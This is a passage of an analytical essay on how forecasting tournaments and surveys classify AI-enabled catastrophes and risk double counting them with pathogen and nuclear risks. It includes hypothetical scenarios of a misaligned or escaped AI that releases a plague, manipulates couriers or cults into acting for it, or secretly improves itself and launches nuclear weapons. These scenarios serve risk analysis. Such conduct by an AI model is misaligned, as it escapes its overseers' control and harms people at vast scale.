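Sandberg and Bostrom say that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". One reason is that they left out non-responses, although some people who skipped a question may have meant zero. This could matter a lot for AI, which a sceptic might have thought too far-fetched to deserve a number. If seven people answered 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the median would be 5%. If another four had left the question blank and meant zero, counting them would lower the median to 1%.

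They also mention the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. The participants had spent days listening to lectures about the end of the world, so they had plenty of examples. Sandberg wrote in a blog post the week after the conference, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), that simply asking people for likelihoods invites "cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern".

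The warning most relevant to classification is about unpacking bias, the tendency to give an event a higher probability when its description lists the ways it could happen. For example, people tend to rate "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" as more likely than "death from an accident", though the two descriptions mean the same thing. *Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, explains this effect by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves.

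Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the effect among doctors. They asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and "none of the above". The other half saw three more diagnoses by name, which the first group should have included under "none of the above". The first group gave that category 50% on average, but the second group gave the same possibilities a total of 69%. The average for gastroenteritis, which both lists named, was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

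In another experiment, 52 specialists in Tel Aviv considered a patient who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. Redelmeier and colleagues concluded that people give too much weight to whichever possibility the question mentions and too little to the rest. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) offers a different explanation, that random errors in recalling evidence are enough to produce the pattern. Under both explanations, people's estimates for the parts tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole.

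The Oxford figures don't show this. Even with nuclear wars counted twice, the individual risks add up to less than the overall estimate of 19%. The participants may still have had the bias, because the list left out many risks that they could include in the overall figure. Several of them wrote in totalitarian world government, climate disasters and threats that nobody can specify. Sandberg's post lists "other bangs", meaning extinction events that nobody has thought of yet, among the top concerns at the conference. Leaving these risks out could easily have hidden any excess in the listed estimates. Medians also don't have to add up the way one consistent person's estimates would.

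Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) give a related example in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of how researchers estimate existential risks. Multiplying the median chance that people build a superintelligence by the median chance that a superintelligence would cause extinction can give a very different result from the median answer to a direct question about extinction from superintelligence. They also point out that averaging many opinions works best when people judge independently, which is hard to ensure when they fill in a form at a conference. They rate simple opinion surveys as medium for rigour and low for handling uncertainty, but every estimate of AI risk they found relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

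Unpacking bias probably affected some subjects more than others. War, nanotechnology and pandemics each had two lines, and nuclear terrorism had one. AI had a single line, restricted to superintelligence. If the form had listed an AI takeover, a terrorist attack planned with AI and a war set off by an AI error separately, participants would probably have given AI more than 5% in total (the overall figure was 19%). Some of the increase would have come from events that the single line didn't cover, and some just from seeing more kinds of AI disaster listed.

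## A forecasting tournament: what its questions count as a cause

Neither Ord nor the Oxford survey gave a rule for deciding what caused a death. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote one for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, at least for nuclear weapons. The rule covers when a weapon counts as the cause of a disaster, how soon before the disaster it must have contributed, and who settles disagreements.

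In the 2022 tournament, 169 forecasters worked first alone and then in teams. Each team wrote a wiki page with the strongest argument for its median forecast, arguments for plausible higher and lower forecasts, and the main points of disagreement. Forecasters could revise their own forecasts until 31 October, and the institute offered prizes for good written reasoning.

For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster gave a probability and also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. Forecasters scored higher when those predictions were closer to the actual forecasts.

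Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard about questions that nobody can check for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes at the time of the review, all of them short-term. But the scoring gives forecasters less reason to study the detailed rules. If most of them skim the rules and picture a war between Russia and the United States, anyone trying to predict their forecasts should picture that war too, whatever else the rules include.

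The institute's publications give different numbers of forecasters in each group. Williams, in a post on the biological questions written with the institute, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, in a similar post on the AI questions, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, as does the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation). Williams's figures are right, because Hadshar's own tables report AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

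### The rules for nuclear weapons

The tournament asked for the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, and separately of extinction from nuclear weapons, by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. The catastrophe question came with these rules:

1. Nuclear weapons must be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths.
2. They are a proximate cause if the event would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" their substantial involvement.
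3. That involvement must come within one year before the event.
4. The deaths must fall within a five-year period and exceed a tenth of the world's population on its first day. The period can't begin before 15 June 2022, and it must end before the date in the question.
5. If reasonable people disagree about whether all this has happened, a panel of experts decides.

Deaths from nuclear winter count toward the toll, so the answer to the question would be yes if the explosions killed less than a tenth of humanity but the cold and famine that followed raised the toll above a tenth.

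The rules also include a quick way to apply the but-for test. If the weapons "could have failed unexpectedly" without making the event much less likely, they were not a proximate cause. A full nuclear exchange clearly passes, because cities would not burn and soot would not fill the sky if the warheads failed to explode. A long conventional war in which one side fires a single small warhead might not pass, even if a billion people died, because most of them would probably have died without it.

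The one-year limit is less clear, because the rules don't say when "the event" occurs. The event presumably begins when people start dying in large numbers. A nuclear winter could kill people for several years, and if each death were a separate event, the later ones would come too long after the explosions to count. That can't be the intention, since the rules expressly include nuclear winter and allow five years for the deaths.

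The Forecasting Research Institute worded the question as "incidents involving nuclear weapons" rather than nuclear war, to avoid arguments about which armed conflicts are wars and to include terrorists as well as states. The question is therefore wider than Ord's line for nuclear war, and it combines two subjects that the Oxford survey kept apart. The institute did not ask about dirty bombs, weapons tests, accidents at nuclear power plants or accidental detonations. A launch in response to a false alarm isn't an accidental detonation, so the war in case C still counts. A launch by an AI with authority to fire on its own would probably count too, even though no human would have decided to attack.

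### One event with several causes

The but-for test comes from law, where it is only part of deciding who is liable. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter in a casebook on injury law, separates it from proximate cause. The but-for test is a factual test of whether the injury would have happened anyway. Proximate cause is a policy judgement about whether the link between the conduct and the injury is close enough to count legally. The tournament's rules merge the two by defining a proximate cause as something that passes the but-for test.

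Lawyers need the second step because the first counts too many things as causes. *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, points out that a chain of but-for causes could in principle go back to the Big Bang. In practice, people pick out a few causes and ignore the rest. The tournament's rules limit which causes count by requiring "substantial involvement" within one year, but several causes can still meet both requirements.

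In case C, the warheads, the AI's false alarm and the officials who believed it were each necessary for the exchange. If the AI question had the same rules as the nuclear question, forecasters who followed both carefully would have to count the exchange under AI and again under nuclear weapons, so following the instructions more closely would increase the double counting.

A but-for test can also leave an event with no cause. The CALI chapter notes that harm with more than one cause may call for a different test. Suppose the two sides in a war fire nuclear weapons and also release an engineered plague, and either alone would have been enough to kill a fifth of humanity. If only one had been used, it would still have killed more than a tenth, and the war would still have been a catastrophe. A strict reading would therefore keep the war out of both categories. A panel of experts would surely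 reject that result, but it would need grounds other than the but-for test.

### The AI questions

As Hadshar quotes it, the extinction question is how likely it is that artificial intelligence "will cause" extinction, as the tournament defines it. The date is again the end of 2030, 2050 or 2100.

Ord's line covers "unaligned" AI and the Oxford survey's covers "superintelligent" AI, but the tournament's question doesn't qualify "AI" at all. An obedient chatbot and a faulty warning system are both artificial intelligence, so Cases B and C, which the other two labels mostly excluded from the AI line, could belong on it here, depending on what the tournament meant by "cause".

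None of the institute's posts on the results quotes the AI questions' rules on causation. Hadshar links to them in a separate document. The Forecasting Research Institute's public package of the tournament's data and code, *xpt-lib*, also includes a file with every question's full text and the clarifications that forecasters received. This section leaves open whether the AI rules include the but-for test or the one-year limit.

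The institute did not handle causation the same way in every question, so the nuclear rules are not a reliable guide to the others. The nuclear question allows only a yes or no answer, but for the question on pathogens that escape from laboratories, Williams describes a rule that allows partial answers. A panel of experts would estimate the chance that an outbreak came from a laboratory, and a 30% chance would count as 0.3 of an event.

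If the AI questions did use the nuclear rules, the one-year limit would cause the most trouble. The limit suits nuclear weapons because a warhead does all its damage on the day it explodes, even if it has sat in a silo for forty years. AI may contribute long before the damage occurs. In case B, the terrorists might get a design from a chatbot in 2040, spend three years learning to grow the pathogen, and release it in 2043. Even if the attack would have been impossible without the chatbot, AI's involvement would have ended too early to count.

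This rule is less likely to exclude case A, because the misaligned AI releases the pathogen as well as designing it. But the problem would return if the pathogen spread silently for two years before making anyone ill. AI would count as the cause if the event begins with the release, but not if it begins with the deaths, because AI's involvement would then have come a year too early.

The two versions of the but-for test can also give different results. If the terrorists have a 60% chance of success with the chatbot and a 20% chance without it, AI is a cause by the quick test, because the attack would be much less likely if the chatbot failed. AI is not a cause by the main definition, because a 20% chance is not "extremely unlikely". The attack would still be AI-enabled in the ordinary sense, which requires only that it would have been far less likely without AI.

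A test that looks at one event at a time may also miss AI's effect. If chatbots raised the chance of a pandemic started by terrorists from 2% to 3%, and never prevented one, a third of the risk would come from AI. But after any such pandemic, a panel that knew nothing else about the attackers could say only that there was a one-in-three chance they would have failed without a chatbot. If the panel had to answer yes or no, it would probably answer no every time, and none of the risk would be attributed to AI. A rule like the one for laboratory escapes would assign a third of each pandemic to AI, which is the right amount on average.

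The opposite problem could appear later in the century. If every laboratory, army and power grid comes to depend on AI, a sudden failure of all AI systems would stop almost any attack. AI would then pass the quick test for nearly every war and deliberate pandemic, including those in which it only kept the power running. Electricity would already pass for most modern wars, though nobody lists it as an existential risk. The requirement of "substantial involvement" might exclude such cases, but the nuclear rules don't define how much involvement is substantial.

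A survey after the tournament asked participants for the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. They had to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arisen by 2070. As Hadshar quotes it, the question does not use the word "cause" and covers extinction from anything, including an asteroid. Hadshar nevertheless labels the answers "AI Extinction risk" and compares them with forecasts of extinction caused by AI. From this comparison, Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates once they assumed such an AI.

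That comparison may not show any increase in risk. The superforecasters' median answer for 2100 was 1%, the same as their median in the tournament for extinction from all causes. Participants may have understood from the context that the survey question was about extinction by AI, in which case Hadshar's conclusion holds. If they took the question literally, though, the matching medians suggest that assuming advanced AI did not change their estimate of total extinction risk.

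### The pathogen questions

The tournament itself had no question about a catastrophe or extinction caused by a pathogen. Hadshar explains that the institute's funders were worried about information hazards (information that could help someone do harm). Teams asked for the best argument that an engineered plague could kill everyone might have written something useful to a terrorist.

The institute asked these pathogen questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament, and requested numbers without reasons. All 89 superforecasters and 14 biological risk experts completed the first survey, but only 73 superforecasters and 7 of those experts completed the second. Comparing the tournament's AI and pathogen figures therefore means comparing forecasts that people had to defend to their teams with answers they never had to explain. There is also no written record of whether anyone was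 thinking of AI when they answered the pathogen questions.

One question covered genetically engineered pathogens and the other covered all other pathogens. Williams gives the thresholds, which are the same as for AI and nuclear weapons, but no rule for deciding causation. The labels sort pandemics by the kind of pathogen, not by who made or released it, so an engineered pathogen released by an AI seems to fit the first label as well as one released by a cult.

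Hadshar's table calls the second group "natural pathogens", which is slightly misleading because the group would include an attack with a stolen sample of smallpox. The sample is not genetically engineered, but the attack would hardly be a natural pandemic. If the chatbot in case B only taught the terrorists to grow a stolen sample, the attack would move from the engineered line to the "natural pathogens" line, alongside outbreaks that start in bats or birds. Few readers would look there for the effects of AI.

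### When the attacker is an AI

The main tournament did include questions about specific ways a biological disaster could start. Forecasters estimated the chance that a state would use a biological weapon, the chance that a non-state actor would, and the number of outbreaks from laboratory escapes. The weapons questions used thresholds of 1,000 and 100,000 deaths.

Williams found it odd that experts gave higher forecasts than superforecasters for deaths from engineered pathogens in general, but the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for the specific routes. One possible explanation is that people did not connect their answers to the two sets of questions. Another is that the experts had other routes in mind, "such as the intentional release of a pathogen by an AI".

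This second explanation works only if an AI does not count as a non-state actor. The institute defined a non-state actor as "any individual, group of individuals, or organization" without a direct official link to a recognised government. An AI that has escaped from its makers is neither a government nor an organisation, and most people would not call it an individual. If "individual" covers only human beings, case A fits neither weapons question. It doesn't fit the question on laboratory escapes very well either, because the release is deliberate.

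The gap closes if the AI works through people. An AI could pay a courier to carry a vial to an airport, or persuade a cult that the attack was its own idea. The courier and the cult's members are individuals, so a panel could count the attack as one by a non-state actor, even if those people didn't know an AI was behind it. An attack by a defence ministry's AI might count as the state's if the AI was following orders, but probably not if it had escaped the ministry's control.

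This applies only to the questions about particular routes. The broader question on engineered pathogens does not depend on who the attacker is, so it probably still covers case A. Case A could therefore be missing from the forecasts about particular routes but appear twice in the broader ones, under both engineered pathogens and AI.

Subtracting the forecasts for the separate routes from the forecast for engineered pathogens as a whole would not measure the gap either. The forecasts use different death thresholds, 100,000 people and a tenth of humanity, and an attacker may use a pathogen that nobody has engineered.

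If Williams's second explanation is right, some of the experts had already included AI in their pathogen forecasts. Adding those forecasts to the AI forecasts would then count part of AI's contribution twice. But Williams offers this explanation only as a possibility. Also, only seven biological risk experts completed the second survey, so one or two unusual answers could greatly change their median.

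### The four cases in the tournament

The table shows how the four test cases would be classified. The second column shows the result if the AI questions used the same rules as the nuclear catastrophe question, and the third shows the result if forecasters had only the ordinary meaning of "cause" to guide them.

| Case | AI question, with the nuclear rules | AI question, with the ordinary meaning of "cause" | Pathogen or nuclear question |
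|---|---|---|---|
| A: a misaligned AI releases a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Engineered pathogens: probably |
| B: terrorists make a pathogen with a chatbot's help | Only if they would almost certainly have failed alone and the help came within the last year | Open to argument | Engineered pathogens: probably |
| C: a faulty AI warning system sets off a nuclear exchange | Yes, unless older equipment would probably have raised the same alarm | Open to argument | Nuclear weapons: yes |
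| D: states go to nuclear war over AI leadership | Open to argument | Probably not | Nuclear weapons: yes |

Case A is likely to count twice under either assumption, because an AI that designs and releases a plague has caused the deaths in any normal sense, and the plague is also an engineered pathogen.

In case C, the warning system has already failed by raising a false alarm, so "failure" in the quick test has to refer to one that leaves the system silent. The officials would then have had no alarm to respond to, so AI passes the test. A forecaster without the nuclear rules might instead blame the officials, or the governments that kept missiles ready to launch within minutes.

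The two versions of the test again give different answers in Case D. If AI had never existed, the states would have had no such rivalry to fight over, so AI seems to pass the basic but-for test. But if the leading state's most advanced system had stopped working a week before the war without its rival finding out, the rival would still have attacked, so AI fails the quick test. It is also doubtful whether something is "involved" in a war just because people are fighting over it. A war over an oil field raises the same doubt about whether oil was the cause.

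### Figures the forecasters had already seen

The notes for the nuclear catastrophe question listed earlier forecasts, starting with Ord's estimate for nuclear war and then the Oxford survey's medians for nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The notes included a warning that Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, and by a later deadline than the question's. Forecasters still saw his number and the survey's before making their own forecasts.

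The list also contained less independent evidence than it seemed to. Its third entry, an article by Benjamin Todd for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave a 10% chance that nuclear war would kill a billion people and a 1% chance that it would end civilisation. For nuclear terrorism, the figures were 1% and 0.03%. All four numbers match the Oxford medians, although the survey asked about human extinction by 2100 and Todd's figures were for the end of civilisation by 2117. Todd almost certainly took them from the survey, so a forecaster who didn't notice would have counted one source as two. The fourth entry, a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, gave a much lower figure of 0.005% for human extinction or a permanent collapse into great suffering.

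People who see a number before they make an estimate tend to stay close to it. Reciprocal scoring could have strengthened that tendency, because someone trying to guess what 168 other people will say has good reason to start from the numbers everyone has just read.

The forecasters' estimates differed from those on the list. A nuclear catastrophe in the tournament had to kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people in 2022, which is slightly fewer than the survey's threshold of a billion. Forecasters who agreed with the survey's 10% should therefore have given a slightly higher figure, but the final medians were 4% for superforecasters and 8% for nuclear experts. The two groups still disagreed after months of discussion, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither did much to change the other's views.

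Recruitment also links the sources. The institute found some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk and through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Ord's *The Precipice* and its estimates are well known. The institute told a reader that it expected its biological risk experts to be more worried about catastrophe than people at an ordinary health security conference. Many of the experts had probably read Ord's book before they saw the tournament's notes.

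The list of earlier forecasts is direct evidence only for the nuclear question. But Ord, the Oxford survey and the tournament all put AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons under separate headings. A forecaster who knew Ord's table might have adopted its categories as well as its numbers, and left a war started by a faulty warning system out of the AI forecast even if the tournament's rules included it.

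## What the tournament's forecasters had in mind

The teams' written explanations, or rationales, are the best evidence of which events forecasters actually counted, which may differ from the events they should have counted under the rules. Hadshar quotes nine teams on the risk from AI. Eight of them mention pathogens or nuclear weapons, either as ways AI could kill people or as dangers AI probably wouldn't cause.

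### Pathogens and nuclear war in the AI forecasts

Forecasters described almost exactly Case A, in which a misaligned AI releases a pathogen. One team reported that many forecasters had thought of a super pathogen, developed or released "either accidentally or intentionally by an AI". Another team listed new pathogens as a possible method but doubted that it would work, because designing one would take a lot of laboratory work as well as intelligence. The team was also unsure that any attacker could kill a tenth of humanity this way, especially without help from the intended victims.

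Forecasters described several ways AI could lead to nuclear war. One argued that armed forces adopt new technology without understanding it well, so "the possibility of AI leading to nuclear war is increasing over time". Another team imagined a version of case A with nuclear weapons in place of the pathogen. Its AI is a military cyberweapon called Stuxnet II, after the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It secretly learns to improve itself, passes a test in which it has to launch a nuclear attack, and then decides to prove itself in the real world.

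One team's rationale for the extinction question closely matches Case C, the false alarm. The team wrote that armed forces want to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack, and might give advanced AI a larger role in the decision because they wrongly believe AI is less likely to launch by mistake.

There is less evidence for the other two cases. One team traced some of the risk to narrow AI (systems that do one kind of task) in areas that are already dangerous, such as war, nuclear material and pathogens. That description could include the terrorists' chatbot in case B, but the team didn't mention terrorists. Another team discussed whether AI would make a nuclear first strike easier, which is one of the fears that could start the war in case D. None of the teams Hadshar quotes described states fighting over who leads in AI.

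The teams also thought of methods that no other question in the tournament covers. One team suggested that an AI might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. So the AI forecasts cover more than pandemics and wars, and the rationales don't show how much each method contributed. A team's rationale may also include arguments that most of its members rejected, and some members wrote much more than others. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, says in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that the forecasters wrote about a million words on AI risk, and that readers of the results see only what the institute's analysts picked out.

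### Why some forecasters expected few such events

Several teams thought that AI would never get the chance to start a nuclear war. One expected that a human would always be involved in the decision. Some members of another expected that no government would give AI sole control over nuclear weapons. A third team's explanation was that nuclear warfare involves delays anyway, so a faster decision gains nothing, while a machine that misread its sensors could cause a disaster. These are good arguments against giving a machine launch authority, but they do less to rule out case C, in which humans make the decision but rely on a machine that has misread its sensors.

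One team expected AI to both increase and reduce nuclear and biological risks. It might make a nuclear first strike easier or harder, or have little effect on deterrence. It might help design deadlier pathogens but also better countermeasures, although producing vaccines on a large scale would take time.

This argument affects the AI and nuclear forecasts differently. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war but also prevents wars that would otherwise have had a 1% chance of happening. The nuclear forecast should stay about the same, because the two effects cancel out. The AI forecast should still include the full 1%, because the question is about what AI will cause, regardless of what it prevents.

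The most common objection to extinction scenarios was that killing everyone is very hard. One team pointed out that a single isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive even the worst biological weapon. Another thought that nuclear or biological attacks on cities would leave scattered groups alive, and a third doubted that an AI would bother to search every small island and jungle village.

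These objections are about whether AI could or would kill people in such ways. In the passages Hadshar quotes, nobody objects that an AI-made plague belongs in the pathogen forecast, or an AI-launched missile in the nuclear one. So forecasters who took these events seriously probably included them under AI.

### Whether the same events entered the other forecasts

Forecasters also raised the effect of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform the world economy, as an uncertainty about nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This may not have changed their forecasts, and the main arguments were about how often countries have used nuclear weapons, how much to read into past close calls, and how bad a nuclear winter would be. The scenario teams mentioned most often was Russia using nuclear weapons because of a defeat in Ukraine or a threat to Vladimir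 Putin's regime.

Forecasters who relied on history may have unintentionally left out AI-enabled wars. The most common starting point was that no nuclear catastrophe had happened in 77 years. Some forecasters then applied a statistical method such as the rule of three, under which an event that has not happened in *n* years probably has a yearly chance below 3/*n*. For 77 years, that ceiling is about 3.9% a year, though a best guess could be far lower. Any estimate of this kind is based on a period when people and older equipment ran the arsenals, so it mostly misses the wars in cases C and D.

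The rules put those wars under both AI and nuclear weapons, but the same forecaster would count them twice only by including them in the AI figure and also raising the nuclear figure to allow for AI. Some may have done so, but the institute's summary doesn't give their number or the size of the increases.

The surveys on pathogens didn't ask for reasons, so the closest written record of forecasters' reasoning is about a smaller disaster. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the main tournament asked for the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years.

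The teams disagreed about how hard it is to make a virus that lethal. Most expected technology to let more people try, but many wondered why a state or terrorist group would choose a weapon it couldn't aim. Case B would fit into this discussion easily, since a chatbot is one of the technologies that could let more people try. Case A, in which an AI releases a plague for its own reasons, would not. Williams's account of the arguments doesn't mention AI. If people pictured the same attackers when they filled in the surveys, most probably left case A out of their pathogen forecasts, but they answered the surveys separately and nobody can check what they pictured.

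### The medians for 2100

The table's figures come from Hadshar, Williams, the Forecasting Research Institute, and Rodriguez and Harris. In the rows for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, the experts are specialists in that row's subject. The totals are answers to a separate question, and the experts' total includes answers from experts in every field.

| Risk | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Experts: catastrophe | Experts: extinction | Group sizes |
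|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% | 88 superforecasters; 30 AI experts (29 for extinction) |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 8% | 0.55% | 88 superforecasters; 13 nuclear experts |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3% | 1% | 73 superforecasters; 7 biorisk experts |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.85% | 0.01% | 73 superforecasters; 7 biorisk experts |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | – | 0.004% | Up to 89 superforecasters; up to 80 experts |
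| Total | 9.05% | 1% | 20% | 6% | Up to 89 superforecasters; up to 80 experts |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Their figure for AI falls by a factor of about 6 from catastrophe to extinction, compared with 54 for nuclear weapons and 80 for engineered pathogens. They therefore seem to have thought that a catastrophe caused by AI was more likely to end in extinction than one caused by nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. The Oxford survey's AI figure didn't fall at all between a billion deaths and extinction.

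The seven biorisk experts' median forecasts were a 3% chance that engineered pathogens would cause a catastrophe and a 1% chance that they would cause extinction, only a threefold difference. A pathogen can't look for survivors, so these experts may have pictured an attacker who would keep attacking, perhaps a cult or an AI. But a median of seven answers is weak evidence for that.

Between the first survey and the last, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from engineered pathogens fell roughly tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. Half of the biorisk experts had dropped out by the last survey, so the rise in their median may reflect who stayed more than any change of mind.

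Very small probabilities are hard to measure. A comment under Hadshar's post points to an experiment in the institute's survey of the public, in which the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An employee of the institute, replying to a similar comment elsewhere, expected a weaker effect among tournament participants because they had more practice with probabilities or had already formed views. Even a much weaker effect could make a figure such as 0.0018% several times larger or smaller.

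The AI experts' medians also depend on which experts are included. The five who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe, compared with 12% for all 30. Hadshar warns that nobody yet knows whether people with this skill are also more accurate about the distant future.

### Why the experts feared pathogens more overall

The biorisk experts' medians for engineered pathogens were almost four times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and a hundred times theirs for extinction. On the specific ways a disaster could start, the two groups were much closer. Williams reports these medians for the number of events by 2050:

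| Event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escapes that kill at least 1,000 people | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 people | 2 | 3.4 |
| Biological attacks by non-state actors that kill at least 100,000 people | 0.038 | 0 |
| Biological attacks by states that kill at least 100,000 people | 0.15 | 0 |

The experts gave lower figures than the superforecasters for the largest attacks. It seems strange to expect no attack that kills 100,000 people and still put a 3% chance on an engineered pathogen killing about 800 million.

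Williams gives two possible explanations. One is that people didn't connect the two sets of answers. The other is that the experts were also thinking of a release by an AI. In that case, their pathogen forecasts would include case A, and very probably the AI forecasts would too.

There are more ordinary explanations too. The questions about routes stop at 2050, but the overall questions run to 2100, so the experts may have expected most of the danger in the second half of the century. Forecasters who saw a 10% chance of one large attack should have answered 0.1, but some may have thought in whole attacks and answered 0. The questions about routes were also optional, and some had very few expert answers.

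The groups may also have agreed about small attacks and disagreed about the worst ones. For an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, the experts' median was 10.25% and the superforecasters' was 4%, a ratio of about 2.6. The ratio rises to 3.75 for a tenth of humanity and to 100 for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the two groups also differed more about extinction than about catastrophe from nuclear weapons, and suggested that they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. If the same is true of pathogens, the gap can be explained without assuming that the experts were thinking about AI.

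### Why high estimates went together

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. This correlation between people's opinions doesn't show whether the disasters themselves would tend to happen in the same possible futures, which is the correlation Ord discussed.

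Double counting would produce such a pattern. Forecasters who count a plague released by an AI under both headings would give two high numbers if they think it likely and two lower ones if they dismiss the idea.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the correlation between forecasters' estimates for different risks might come from different views of "how fragile or resilient the world is", including whether regulation usually works. A person who expects governments to handle every crisis badly will give high estimates for AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons without counting any event twice. People also use small numbers differently, so one forecaster may write 1% for something very unlikely and another 0.001%.

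One risk can also raise another. The institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. Those most worried about AI said a war between major powers by 2030 would greatly change their estimates. Karger suggested that such a war could speed up investment in AI, which might make biological attacks more likely. Someone who expects a war therefore has a reason to raise their forecasts for war, AI and biological attacks, even if each catastrophe counts toward only one of the three.

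If forecasters double counted, their AI estimates should correlate with their pathogen and nuclear estimates but not with their asteroid estimates, since AI doesn't cause asteroid impacts. Anyone with the individual forecasts could check this. The published findings offer only weak and mixed evidence. Forecasters who were good at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates for every source of risk, which suggests a general outlook or a habit with numbers. But experts and superforecasters gave almost the same median for extinction from other natural causes, so the experts did not simply give higher numbers for everything.

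### How the forecasts have aged

The forecasters made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of them knew about earlier language models such as GPT-3, but few people had seen a chatbot that could coach a beginner through a technical task, as in case B.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored the short-term questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of that at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove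 for decades.

The same people overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so this was not general pessimism about technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that experts and superforecasters made the same mistake after the tournament. They expected certain AI abilities relevant to biology no earlier than 2030, when AI already had some of them.

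Some of the reasoning behind the low AI forecasts now looks weaker. One team wrote that current AI research would not lead to artificial general intelligence and that something better would have to replace deep learning. Forecasters who gave a low figure mainly for that reason should now give a higher one.

Expectations of slow progress only partly explain the low figures. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, well before the 2100 deadline. In the later project with 22 people, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields, yet they put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1%. Faster progress gives AI more years in which to do harm, but the argument about isolated tribes still applies. A comment under Hadshar's post quotes the blog Astral Codex Ten, which said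 that the institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and that most did not want to change their forecasts.

The accuracy review also can't show which group's risk estimates deserve more trust. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the short-term questions overall, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk. The experts came closer on AI progress, but forecasting progress is a different skill from judging whether capable AI would kill people.

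The medians are best read as a record of what these forecasters thought in October 2022. Updating them may mean revising more than the AI figure. If AI has made it easier to build a pathogen or start a war by mistake, the pathogen and nuclear figures are out of date too, because those questions cover such events and many of the forecasts relied on a history without AI. Raising only the AI figure would make AI look larger relative to the other risks than the same forecasters might judge it if they answered every question again today.

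## Studies that ask for AI's contribution directly

A forecaster can classify an AI-enabled pandemic as a pandemic and still show how much AI adds to the risk by forecasting the same event twice. One forecast is of the overall risk, and the other, called a conditional forecast, assumes that AI has gained some dangerous ability.

### The same epidemic with and without an AI ability

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, used this method in 2025 to study language models and biological weapons. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated how that chance would change under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do and some about safeguards.

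| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are measures to stop users from tricking a model into giving forbidden help, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

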